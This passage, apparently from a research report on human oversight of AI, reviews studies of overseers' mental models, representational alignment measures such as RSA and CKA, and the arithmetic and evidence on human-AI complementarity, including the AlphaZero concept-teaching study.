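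Drivers' behavior at a takeover is harder to fake. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people used an automated car repeatedly before its system failed. One group had already encountered the system's limits and the other had not, which lets researchers test whether drivers with only good experiences are slower to step in.

Testers should ask drivers what they expected as well as watch how they take over from an automated car, because a driver may know exactly what is coming and still steer clumsily, or may brake at the right moment by luck. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 people took over a simulated car and answered questions about the scene, with each answer scored 1, 0 or −1. They averaged 3.9 points when they avoided a collision and 2.8 when they did not. The difference is in the expected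 direction, but the sample is too small to settle much.

### How people judge an AI system's abilities

An overseer's general ideas about AI also influence her expectations of a particular system. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied these ideas with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It explains a test score by the person's ability and the difficulty of the questions:

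score = f(ability − difficulty)

Here f turns the difference into a number of correct answers, with some randomness. Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to beliefs. If someone guesses how well another person or an AI system did on many sets of questions, we can infer from the guesses how able she thinks that person or system is and how hard she thinks each set is for them.

In one study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as good as the people on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for people and for AI came from what participants believed about AI.

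Participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the stronger AI systems about 0.6 points above equally good people.

Participants also expected an AI that was strong or weak in one topic to be similarly strong or weak in others. Those who worked with a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, although on average they had already underestimated it in math and video games. They learned that its ability varied by topic, but never fully learned how much.

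To find out whether people's view of their own ability mattered, Kelly and colleagues compared three accounts of how people might judge someone else. The table shows how well each account predicted participants' next estimates. Scores closer to zero are better, and random guessing scores −2.56.

| How participants might judge the other | Another person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| As having the same ability and finding the same questions hard | −2.69 | −3.36 |
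| As finding the same questions hard, but having a different ability | −2.00 | −2.18 |
| Without reference to themselves | −2.13 | −2.13 |

People seem to use themselves as a starting point when they judge another person, but less so when they judge an AI, although the last two accounts differ only slightly for AI. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected other people to have done badly too, but expected the AI to score about the same as usual.

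The AI systems in the study are long out of date, and answering trivia questions differs from the work overseers do. The results still suggest asking overseers about each kind of task separately, because an overall rating would hide the belief that a system good at one thing is good at everything.

### Feeling informed

Using a system can make people more confident without teaching them much. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites an old finding that merely seeing a spreadsheet produce values made users more confident, even with no sign of whether the values were right. *General Scales* cites research that found longer explanations from language models make users more confident, whether or not the explanations are accurate.

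In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people rate a chatbot on six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, before and after talking to it for ten minutes. They compared the ratings with scores calculated from the chatbot's internal activations. Nobody could see those scores in the first session. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a chatbot willing to play any role.

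In a second session, some people saw the scores on a display, and their ratings moved moderately closer to those scores. By the end, people who never had the display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale than at the start, while those who had used it showed no such increase.

A test of overseers' beliefs depends on what those beliefs are graded against. One participant gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy because its replies were kind, but its activation score for empathy was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error, but the score could be wrong instead, since they validated it with artificial prompts and simulated conversations. People with the display had also seen the scores the researchers used to grade them. An overseer has to anticipate what a system does, so it is usually safer to grade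 beliefs against the system's behavior.

People can also learn from the test itself. A driver who is asked whether they or the car is steering will start watching for it, and may do better in the next test than on the road. Testers can limit this by holding back some questions for later, and by comparing trained people with a group that gets the same practice but no training, as Karny and colleagues did.

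### When to retest and when to stop

Experience does not reliably correct a bad mental model. In the AAA Foundation's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), a US study of driver assistance, drivers who began with good knowledge of their systems understood them better after six months. Those who began with poor knowledge did not improve, and some got worse. Knowledge scores also did not predict how drivers handled unusual situations in a simulator, which the researchers attributed to the small sample.

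No accepted interval exists for retesting overseers. A sensible policy is to test them before they start, after about a month and again at six months, then adjust the schedule to how much they have forgotten. Knowledge of rare failures will probably fade first, because nothing in normal use refreshes it, so every test should cover them. Overseers also need a new test whenever the developer changes the model, the software around it or the rules for taking control. For an AI agent, that could mean several tests a year.

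There is also no accepted score below which an organization must stop using a system, and the EU AI Act does not set one. An organization can work one out from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose a system fails in 500 of the 10,000 cases it handles each year, and the organization can accept at most 25 undetected failures. Its overseers then have to catch 95% of the failures. An overseer who catches 70%, like the second overseer in the example, would miss 150.

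A high standard is also hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 95% of failures, an overseer would have to catch 59 out of 59. Few organizations can collect that many realistic failures for each overseer. Those that can't should have the software block the most harmful actions until someone has checked them, rather than rely on the overseer alone.

An overseer who fails a pass-or-fail question, such as who has control of the system or how to stop it, should not supervise it until she has retrained and passed a new test. If many overseers make the same mistake, the organization should suspend the system and review its design, because the next group will probably make that mistake too.

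## Measuring whether neural networks represent things as people do

Tests of overseers' beliefs compare what people expect with what a system does. Researchers can also look inside a neural network to test whether it organizes the world as people do. An input such as a photograph of a dog produces a set of numbers in each of the network's layers. These numbers, called activations, are the network's representation of the input. If the activations for a dog are closer to those for a wolf than to those for a car, the network relates the three as most people would.

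Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as people and a neural network, represent the same items in the same relations. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, surveyed the work on it in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and found that researchers pursue three aims:

- **Measuring** alignment means finding out how similar two systems' representations are, usually by giving both the same items.
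- **Bridging** means bringing the two into a shared space. For example, researchers can map an image network and a text network into one space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the word "dog".
- **Increasing** alignment means changing at least one of the systems. Most researchers change the network, though people can also learn a machine's concepts.

### Inferring what people represent

Researchers can't observe a person's representation of a dog directly, so they infer it from the person's judgments or brain activity. They may ask people to rate how similar two things are, or to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together. In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that differs most, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. This avoids the problem that two people may see the same similarity but rate it differently,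 one as 7 out of 10 and the other as 5. With brain recordings, researchers count two pictures as similar if they produce similar patterns of activity.

Many studies use people's choices of the odd one out among three items from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 online workers. Those choices cover only about one in 700 possible triplets, so researchers fit a model that places each object along a few dozen dimensions, such as how metallic or animal-related it is, and use it to predict the remaining choices.

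People also disagree with each other. Hebart's team collected 25 choices for each of 1,000 triplets and found that even a perfect predictor could match only about 67% of individual choices. A network that matches 60% is therefore doing well, since guessing would match 33%.

### Representational similarity analysis

A network may have thousands of activations per picture, and none of them corresponds to a particular human dimension. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids having to match them up. It compares distances between items:

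1. For every pair of items, measure how dissimilar the two are to people.
2. For the same pairs, measure how far apart the network's activations are.
3. Correlate the two lists.

In symbols, RSA = ρ(d<sub>H</sub>, d<sub>N</sub>), where d<sub>H</sub> and d<sub>N</sub> are the lists of dissimilarities for the humans and the network. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation for ρ, which considers only the order of the pairs. If no pairs tie:

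ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (m × (m² − 1))

Here m is the number of pairs. Suppose we compare a dog, a wolf, a toy dog and a toy car, which make six pairs. The table ranks the pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (6).

| Pair | People | Network | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and toy dog | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Wolf and toy dog | 3 | 4 | 1 |
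| Toy dog and toy car | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Dog and toy car | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wolf and toy car | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36 ÷ 210 = 0.83. Despite this high score, the network puts the toy dog closer to the toy car than to the dog. An overseer who relied on the score might wrongly expect the network to treat a toy dog as a kind of dog.

An odd-one-out test on the same data gives a much worse result. The four items make four triplets, and people and the network agree on only two of them. Given the dog, the toy dog and the toy car, for example, people would pick out the toy car and the network would pick out the dog.

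### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), in 2019. It starts from two tables of numbers, X for people and Y for the network, with a row for each item and a column for each dimension. The numbers for people can come from brain recordings or from a model fitted to their judgments. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of CKA is:

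CKA(X, Y) = ‖X<sup>T</sup>Y‖² ÷ (‖X<sup>T</sup>X‖ × ‖Y<sup>T</sup>Y‖)

Each entry of X<sup>T</sup>Y measures how strongly one human dimension and one network dimension vary together across the items. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose people represented our four items only by whether they are shaped like a dog (1, 1, 1, 0), and the network only by whether they are toys (0, 0, 1, 1). After centering, X<sup>T</sup>Y is −0.5, X<sup>T</sup>X is 0.75 and Y<sup>T</sup>Y is 1, so CKA is (−0.5)<sup>2</sup> ÷ (0.75 × 1), or 0.33. If the network also represented shape, CKA would rise to 0.75. Unlike RSA with rank correlation, CKA depends on the size of the differences between items as well as their order.

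### Making vision networks more human-like

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) investigates what makes a vision network's odd-one-out choices resemble people's. Size and architecture had essentially no effect, and better image classifiers were hardly more human-like (correlation 0.10). Training data and objectives mattered much more. The same architecture gave substantially different results with different training objectives, and networks trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied sets of pictures, matched people better. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' representations, while sports-related and royal objects were not. The researchers concluded that making networks bigger would probably not be enough to make their representations human-like.

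Three years later, a team that included two of the same researchers tried to increase alignment directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a paper in *Nature*, started from the observation that vision networks capture similarities between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, better than broad relations. One network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, because the pictures had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. The method, called AligNet, has three steps:

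1. Transform the representations of one large vision network, the "teacher", so that its odd-one-out choices and its uncertainty resemble people's on THINGS.
2. Have the teacher judge a huge number of new triplets from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.
3. Train other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgments, while keeping them close to their original state.

In the 2023 framework's terms, the first step builds a bridge to the human similarity space and the third increases alignment. The researchers then tested the networks on a new set of human odd-one-out choices at different levels of abstraction. The table shows how often the networks matched the majority's choice, and how often one person matched the majority of the others.

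| What the choice involved | Networks before | Networks after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The networks improved most on broad categories, where the worst network had started barely above chance. After training, they also tended to be less certain about the broad-category choices that took people longer.

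This makes the networks resemble an average person, which may not be what an overseer wants. In the paper's preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that representations may vary between people and cultures, that their models ignored context, and that human judgment has flaws that a technical system should perhaps not copy.

### Language models

Some work on language models also finds a close resemblance. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that these representations are aligned with those of large language models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analyzed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about the THINGS objects from people and from two models that are now several generations old, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model. They fitted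 66 dimensions to each group's judgments, and the models' dimensions aligned strongly with people's and with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories.

Results for figurative language are less favorable. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several language models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. GPT-4's average ratings were close to people's. But when the researchers used RSA to compare the patterns of similarity among sentences, the models matched people less well than one group of people matched another, particularly on idioms and Gen Z slang. Three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters gave much the same patterns, so size again made little difference. The study applied RSA to ratings,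 so it shows how the models' judgments relate to one another but doesn't measure their activations.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight mid-sized language models' judgments with their activations. In one task, a model repeatedly chose from a list of 16 words the two most closely related to a given noun. In the other, it listed five words it associated with the noun. The researchers used more than 17 million trials on 5,000 nouns to work out which nouns each model treated as similar.

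The similarities inferred from the choices correlated 0.43 on average with those in the activations, and the similarities inferred from free association only 0.18. The similarities in the other seven models' activations correlated much more strongly, at 0.74. So even a model's own behavior, at least on tasks like these, only partly reveals its internal geometry. Inferring human-like behavior from human-like activations requires similar caution.

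### Does alignment improve anything?

A network that organizes the world as people do might need fewer examples to learn a new human category. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted something odder, which is that networks with either high or low alignment should learn faster than those in the middle. They imagined a teacher who answers questions of the form "Is this closer to A than to B?" If the teacher and the learner disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer carries this much information, in bits:

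information = 1 + ε log<sub>2</sub> ε + (1 − ε) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ε)

An answer provides 0.53 bits of information at ε = 0.1 and none at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.9, it again provides 0.53 bits, because a learner who knows that the teacher's answers are usually the reverse of its own can flip them.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human judgments, and found the predicted U-shaped relationship between alignment with people and the ability to learn from a few examples of each category. The formula explains the low-alignment end of the U only if the least aligned networks disagree with people on more than half of the comparisons, which seems a lot for networks trained on human labels. Better-aligned networks also did better on photographs that fool most networks and on unusual versions of familiar objects, such as sketches, even after the researchers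 accounted for ordinary accuracy. Because the networks differed in many other ways, this does not prove that alignment caused the improvement. The researchers describe alignment as often sufficient for these benefits, but not necessary.

The *Nature* paper has stronger evidence because it compared networks before and after changing them. With one labeled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that most networks misclassify, and it improved on all four tests in which the new pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures.

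These benefits do not extend to every task. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people learn hidden rules from pictures, such as which of two cartoon dinosaurs wanted metallic objects. They then tested how well 86 networks' representations predicted people's choices as they learned. Networks that other researchers had made more human-like did not consistently predict these choices better than the originals. Larger networks predicted them better than smaller ones, contrary to the 2022 result, so the effect of size also depends on the task.

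Alignment may also help a machine teach. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 480 people learned to label items on a grid from a few examples that a machine teacher had chosen. The teacher had a grid of the same items, and its alignment with the student measured how closely the two arrangements matched. A teacher with every label correct but an alignment of 0.3 was about as effective as one with 40% of its labels wrong but an alignment of 0.8.

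The researchers varied the error rates afterwards by calculation, and the pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid. The task was also very simple, and "alignment" meant only the arrangement of the grid. Still, the result is a plausible reason for caution when explaining a system to overseers through examples, because an example that is typical for the system may be strange to the person.

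### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Different measures can rank the same networks differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a comparison in which networks' RSA and CKA scores correlated only 0.64. Demircan and colleagues found that networks that did well on their learning tasks tended to match people's THINGS odd-one-out choices better (a correlation of 0.54), but tended to score lower on a measure of whether networks use the same parts of a picture as people (−0.48). A network can apparently become more human-like in one respect and less so in another. *MAME*, a study of which changes to an image people and networks notice, similarly found that the two were aligned on high-level features but differed in low-level processing.

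The design of the network and the size of the test also affect the scores. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), researchers should correct for a network's width and depth before comparing scores. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that CKA approaches its maximum when there are few items and many dimensions, which is common with brain recordings. Researchers must also choose which layer to compare. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the best match to people came in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on images and text.

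The choice of items can matter even more. In our example, leaving out the toy car leaves only three pairs, which people and the network rank in the same order. The correlation then rises from 0.83 to 1 and no longer shows the disagreement.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measured this effect with vowels, whose correct arrangement is known from acoustics. It compared 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages. In English, networks trained on audio scored 0.0545 higher than simple sound measurements. But when two analysts each picked five vowels at random, the gaps they found differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice that advantage. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories make a poor network look better than it is.

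Their results also show why a score means little without a baseline. The trained audio networks scored 0.90 against the acoustic reference, but the simple sound measurements scored 0.85. Networks with random weights scored 0.50, and a network trained only on images scored 0.33.

A more basic problem is that people and networks may use representations with similar geometry differently. For example, one classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its activations might still arrange wolves, huskies and other animals much as people do, with snow accounting for only a small part of the differences between pictures. If the last layer bases its answer on that small part, the network could get a high similarity score and still call a husky in the snow a wolf.

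*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) showed mathematically that two simple two-layer networks can have similar representations but compute different things, or compute the same thing with different representations. Networks whose output must withstand random changes to their weights have less freedom in how they represent things, because they must use representations suited to the task. Representational similarity may therefore be more informative about some networks than others. Language models can also behave similarly while representing things differently. In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), different models' predictions all correlated well with people's behavior on one language task, though the models' internal representations were starkly different.

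### What an overseer can learn from a score

An overseer needs to predict what a system will do, and none of these studies tested whether people can better predict a network's behavior when its representations are more like their own. Demircan and colleagues came closest, but they used networks to predict people. A high alignment score should therefore not replace testing whether the overseer's beliefs about the system match its behavior.

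Alignment could still plausibly help, because an overseer can predict a system that makes the same choices as people by asking what she would do herself. Agreement between choices supports this shortcut more directly than agreement between activations, and she can check it without access to the network's internals. But the agreement has to hold in the cases that matter. Agreement about cats and furniture is of little use to a driver if her car groups a child in a costume with street signs.

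The individual disagreements are probably more useful than the score. A developer could list the pairs on which people and the network differ most, then test whether the system behaves unexpectedly on them. In our example, the toy dog and the toy car would come first. If the system does behave unexpectedly, the developer can alter the representation and see whether the behavior changes. This gives better evidence than any correlation that the system uses the representation. Overseers can then learn about the cases that remain.

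The same approach could work for the hiring system. If recruiters group candidates by experience and the system groups them by accent, the mismatch would be a good reason to test whether changing only the accent changes a candidate's score. A perfect match would offer little reassurance, because the recruiters and the system may share prejudices.

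## Does sharing representations reduce the benefit of working together?

A person and an AI system benefit from working together because they know different things and make different errors. If they saw everything alike, neither could correct the other's mistakes. A serious objection to making their representations more alike is therefore that it should reduce this benefit.

Researchers call the benefit of working together complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI system together outperform the better of the two alone. Outperforming the person is not enough, because the system alone might outperform the pair.

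### The arithmetic

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 80 right. How much they can gain by working together depends on how many questions they both get wrong.

| | Errors are independent | 16 errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 76 |
| Only one right | 32 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| At least one right | 96 | 84 |
| Pair's score if it settles 60% of disagreements correctly | 83.2 | 80.8 |
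| Pair's score if it settles 50% correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Pair's score if it settles 40% correctly | 76.8 | 79.2 |

When both parties are equally accurate, the general rule is:

pair's accuracy = accuracy of each + (share of disagreements) × (share settled correctly − 0.5)

Differences between the human and the AI therefore help only if the pair can tell who is right when they disagree. If the pair does no better than chance at this, the differences don't help, and if it does worse than chance, they do harm.

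Disagreement is also useful as a warning. The pair agrees on a wrong answer only 4 times if their errors are independent, but 16 times if 16 of their errors coincide. In those cases there is no disagreement to prompt a check, as happened when the crew and autopilot relied on the same wrong position.

Sharing representations can make the person and the system more accurate as well as making their errors overlap, so it does not necessarily lower their combined score. If each learned enough from the other to reach 85, they would score 85 together even if they then agreed on everything, which is better than 83.2. Similar representations do not always lead to similar errors, so it is better to count shared errors directly than to infer them from similarity.

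### How different are the errors?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image classifiers sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories. A statistical model combined the answers of two people, two classifiers, or one of each, and estimated the correlation between the pair's underlying scores for the categories. The correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65–0.75 for two classifiers.

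Because of this difference, adding a classifier to a person could help more than adding a second person, even if the classifier was the less accurate of the two. But mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of classifiers only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. According to the model, this requirement would still hold to some extent even if the correlation were zero.

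Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible, and note that this conflicts with the goal of building models that process information as people do. This is good support for the objection, but the study used old classifiers. The people in it also never saw the classifiers' answers, so it does not show what happens when people have to settle the disagreements themselves.

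In some kinds of work, people may gain less from working with language models because the two tend to make similar errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to argue against the human view, or to predict and correct human errors, did not reliably change this. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that a team that chooses between answers by confidence can gain only if the correlation between its members' errors is below a threshold. If both members are nearly perfect, the correlation has to be close to zero.

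In oversight work, though, people and AI still seem to have plenty to gain from working together. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting deception or judging whether an agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and the language model Sonnet was right 65.3%. At least one of the two was right on 78.0% of the questions. Errors were also less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and another model, Gemini (0.60).

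### Telling who is right

When one party is more accurate, settling just over half of the disagreements correctly is no longer enough for complementarity. In the study by Shi and colleagues, only Sonnet was right on 15.5% of the questions and only the people were right on 12.7%. Always choosing Sonnet would settle 55% of these cases correctly, so a pair has to exceed that rate.

Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, even the best selection rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

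To outperform its better member, a team may have to resolve well over half of its disagreements correctly. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of language models and a panel of experts judged 89 pitches for management research. The models were right on 56 and the experts on 37. Only the models were right on 32 pitches, and only the experts on 13, so a team combining the two would have to settle more than 71% of these disagreements correctly to beat the models alone. The study doesn't provide a rule for doing so.

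In most experiments on people working with AI, a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, of this and other kinds, published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23).

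The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Two tasks from a single research project show the pattern, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
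| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the arithmetic well.

More capable models have not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers for an October 2026 update on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first.

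### Sharing answers or sharing strengths

Sharing a view of a particular case can make the judgments of a human overseer and an AI system less independent, but sharing knowledge of what each is good at does not carry this risk.

Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are about daytime scenes and 50 are about night scenes. The person gets 46 right by day and 34 at night, while the system gets 34 and 46, so each scores 80. If they use knowledge of each other's strengths to assign the daytime questions to the person and the night questions to the system, they score 92 together without comparing their views of any scene. Research on human teams also finds that teams tend to perform better when members know who knows what.

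The picture study offers some evidence for this. For the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model used only their answers. Correcting for the mistakes that people and classifiers typically made in each category raised this to 67.4%. Adding both parties' confidence raised it to 74.8%. The update by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together did better, relative to the stronger party alone, when they handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the tasks that researchers chose to divide may have differed from the others in other ways.

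Knowledge of strengths has to be accurate to help, and people don't acquire it easily, as the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues showed.

Sharing a view of the case has worked less well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to leave room for a gain from working together.

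On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw which words had most influenced the AI reached 88%, which was not significantly different. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and the harm roughly canceled out.

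The book reviews were partly an exception, because people corrected the AI's mistakes more often with the explanation than without it. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned from this to rely on the AI less. Every group that had AI help also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment cannot separate the gain from seeing the confidence from the gain from seeing the recommendation.

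Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with newer models. One form of help showed people Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | Three answers from Sonnet | Question divided by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
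| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The researchers did not design these comparisons between conditions to establish cause, so the help may not explain the whole difference. The results still fit the objection closely, since people who had seen the model's view repeated more of its mistakes.

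The timing of sharing may matter as much as the content. Shi and colleagues propose having people decide before they see the AI's answer, as in one of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tried. Another option they propose is to show people evidence without the model's verdict, and they cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only search results.

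None of this is an argument for different beliefs about who is in control, where the disagreement is itself the danger.

### When knowing strengths is not enough

In the day-and-night example, the pair gained because each party was better at a recognizable kind of case. If each had been right in 40 of the 50 scenes by day and 40 of the 50 at night, knowing this would not have helped. To gain from working together, they would have had to judge who was right about each scene, which can require the other party's concepts.

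Suppose an AI agent warns a programmer that her code has a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. She has tested the code and thinks it is fine. If she knows what a race condition is, she can check the warning by looking for the two operations. Otherwise she can only go by how often the agent's similar warnings have been right, and that record is the same whether this warning is right or wrong.

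Shared concepts also let a person and an AI do more than choose between their two initial answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that they can reach a conclusion that neither proposed at first. The arithmetic above leaves this out because it counts a case as lost when both start out wrong. The programmer and the agent might each suspect the wrong part of the code and still find the fault by combining what they know, which requires them to understand each other's reasons.

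The distinction works best when the parties can divide a task in advance. When they have to decide together, they need enough shared concepts to judge each other's reasons, but they don't need to form the same first impression. Shared concepts and first impressions are hard to separate completely, since a new concept changes what a person notices the next time.

### Systems that know more than their overseers

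As a system becomes more accurate than the person working with it, the person must judge their disagreements much more reliably to improve on the system's answers. Suppose the system is right in 95 of 100 cases and the person in 80, with independent errors. Then only the system is right in 19 cases, and only the person is right in 4. The person can improve on the system's 95 only by settling more than 19 of those 23 disagreements correctly, or about 83%. Someone who lacks the concepts behind the system's answers is unlikely to do this.

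One response is to restrict the system to concepts people already understand. For example, a chess program could play only moves that a grandmaster would find natural. Its games would be easier to follow, but it would give up some of its best moves. The alternative is to teach people the concepts the system uses.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They argue that most research on explaining AI deals only with knowledge shared by people and machines, and neglects knowledge found only in the machine.

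They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that led it to choose a sequence of moves. They kept a pattern, which they call a concept, only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system could learn it from examples. They then found chess positions that illustrated each concept and used them as puzzles.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part in three phases:

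1. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
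| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, sometimes with moves that break ordinary rules of good play. The grandmaster who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four plans before the lesson and two after it.

Another concept, playing for space while behind in material, did not transfer. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero to factors such as king safety. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one.

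The study was small and had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier. Still, the study is encouraging evidence that people can learn some things from a machine that no person knew, at least if they are among the world's best at the task. The lesson brought the grandmasters' representations closer to AlphaZero's by adding to their knowledge, without reducing AlphaZero's abilities.

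The scoring counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a grandmaster who picked up one of AlphaZero's blind spots would also have scored higher. This matters little in chess, where AlphaZero is usually right, but it is important for oversight. An overseer who learns an AI agent's concepts also needs practice on cases the agent gets wrong, with answers from another source.

People do not always have to learn a system's concepts to check its work. Shi and colleagues suggest that systems could produce evidence, tests or smaller claims that people can verify even when they could not have found the answer themselves. A programmer can test an agent's code without understanding how the agent came up with it. But a test covers only what it measures, so someone still has to know which tests matter.

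### Accuracy and control

With the fake hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73% for the AI alone to 69% when people worked with it. If accuracy were the only aim, the people should have been left out. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* argues more generally that when an AI is simply better than the person it advises, the person would do best to always follow it, and only ethical or legal reasons could justify involving a person.

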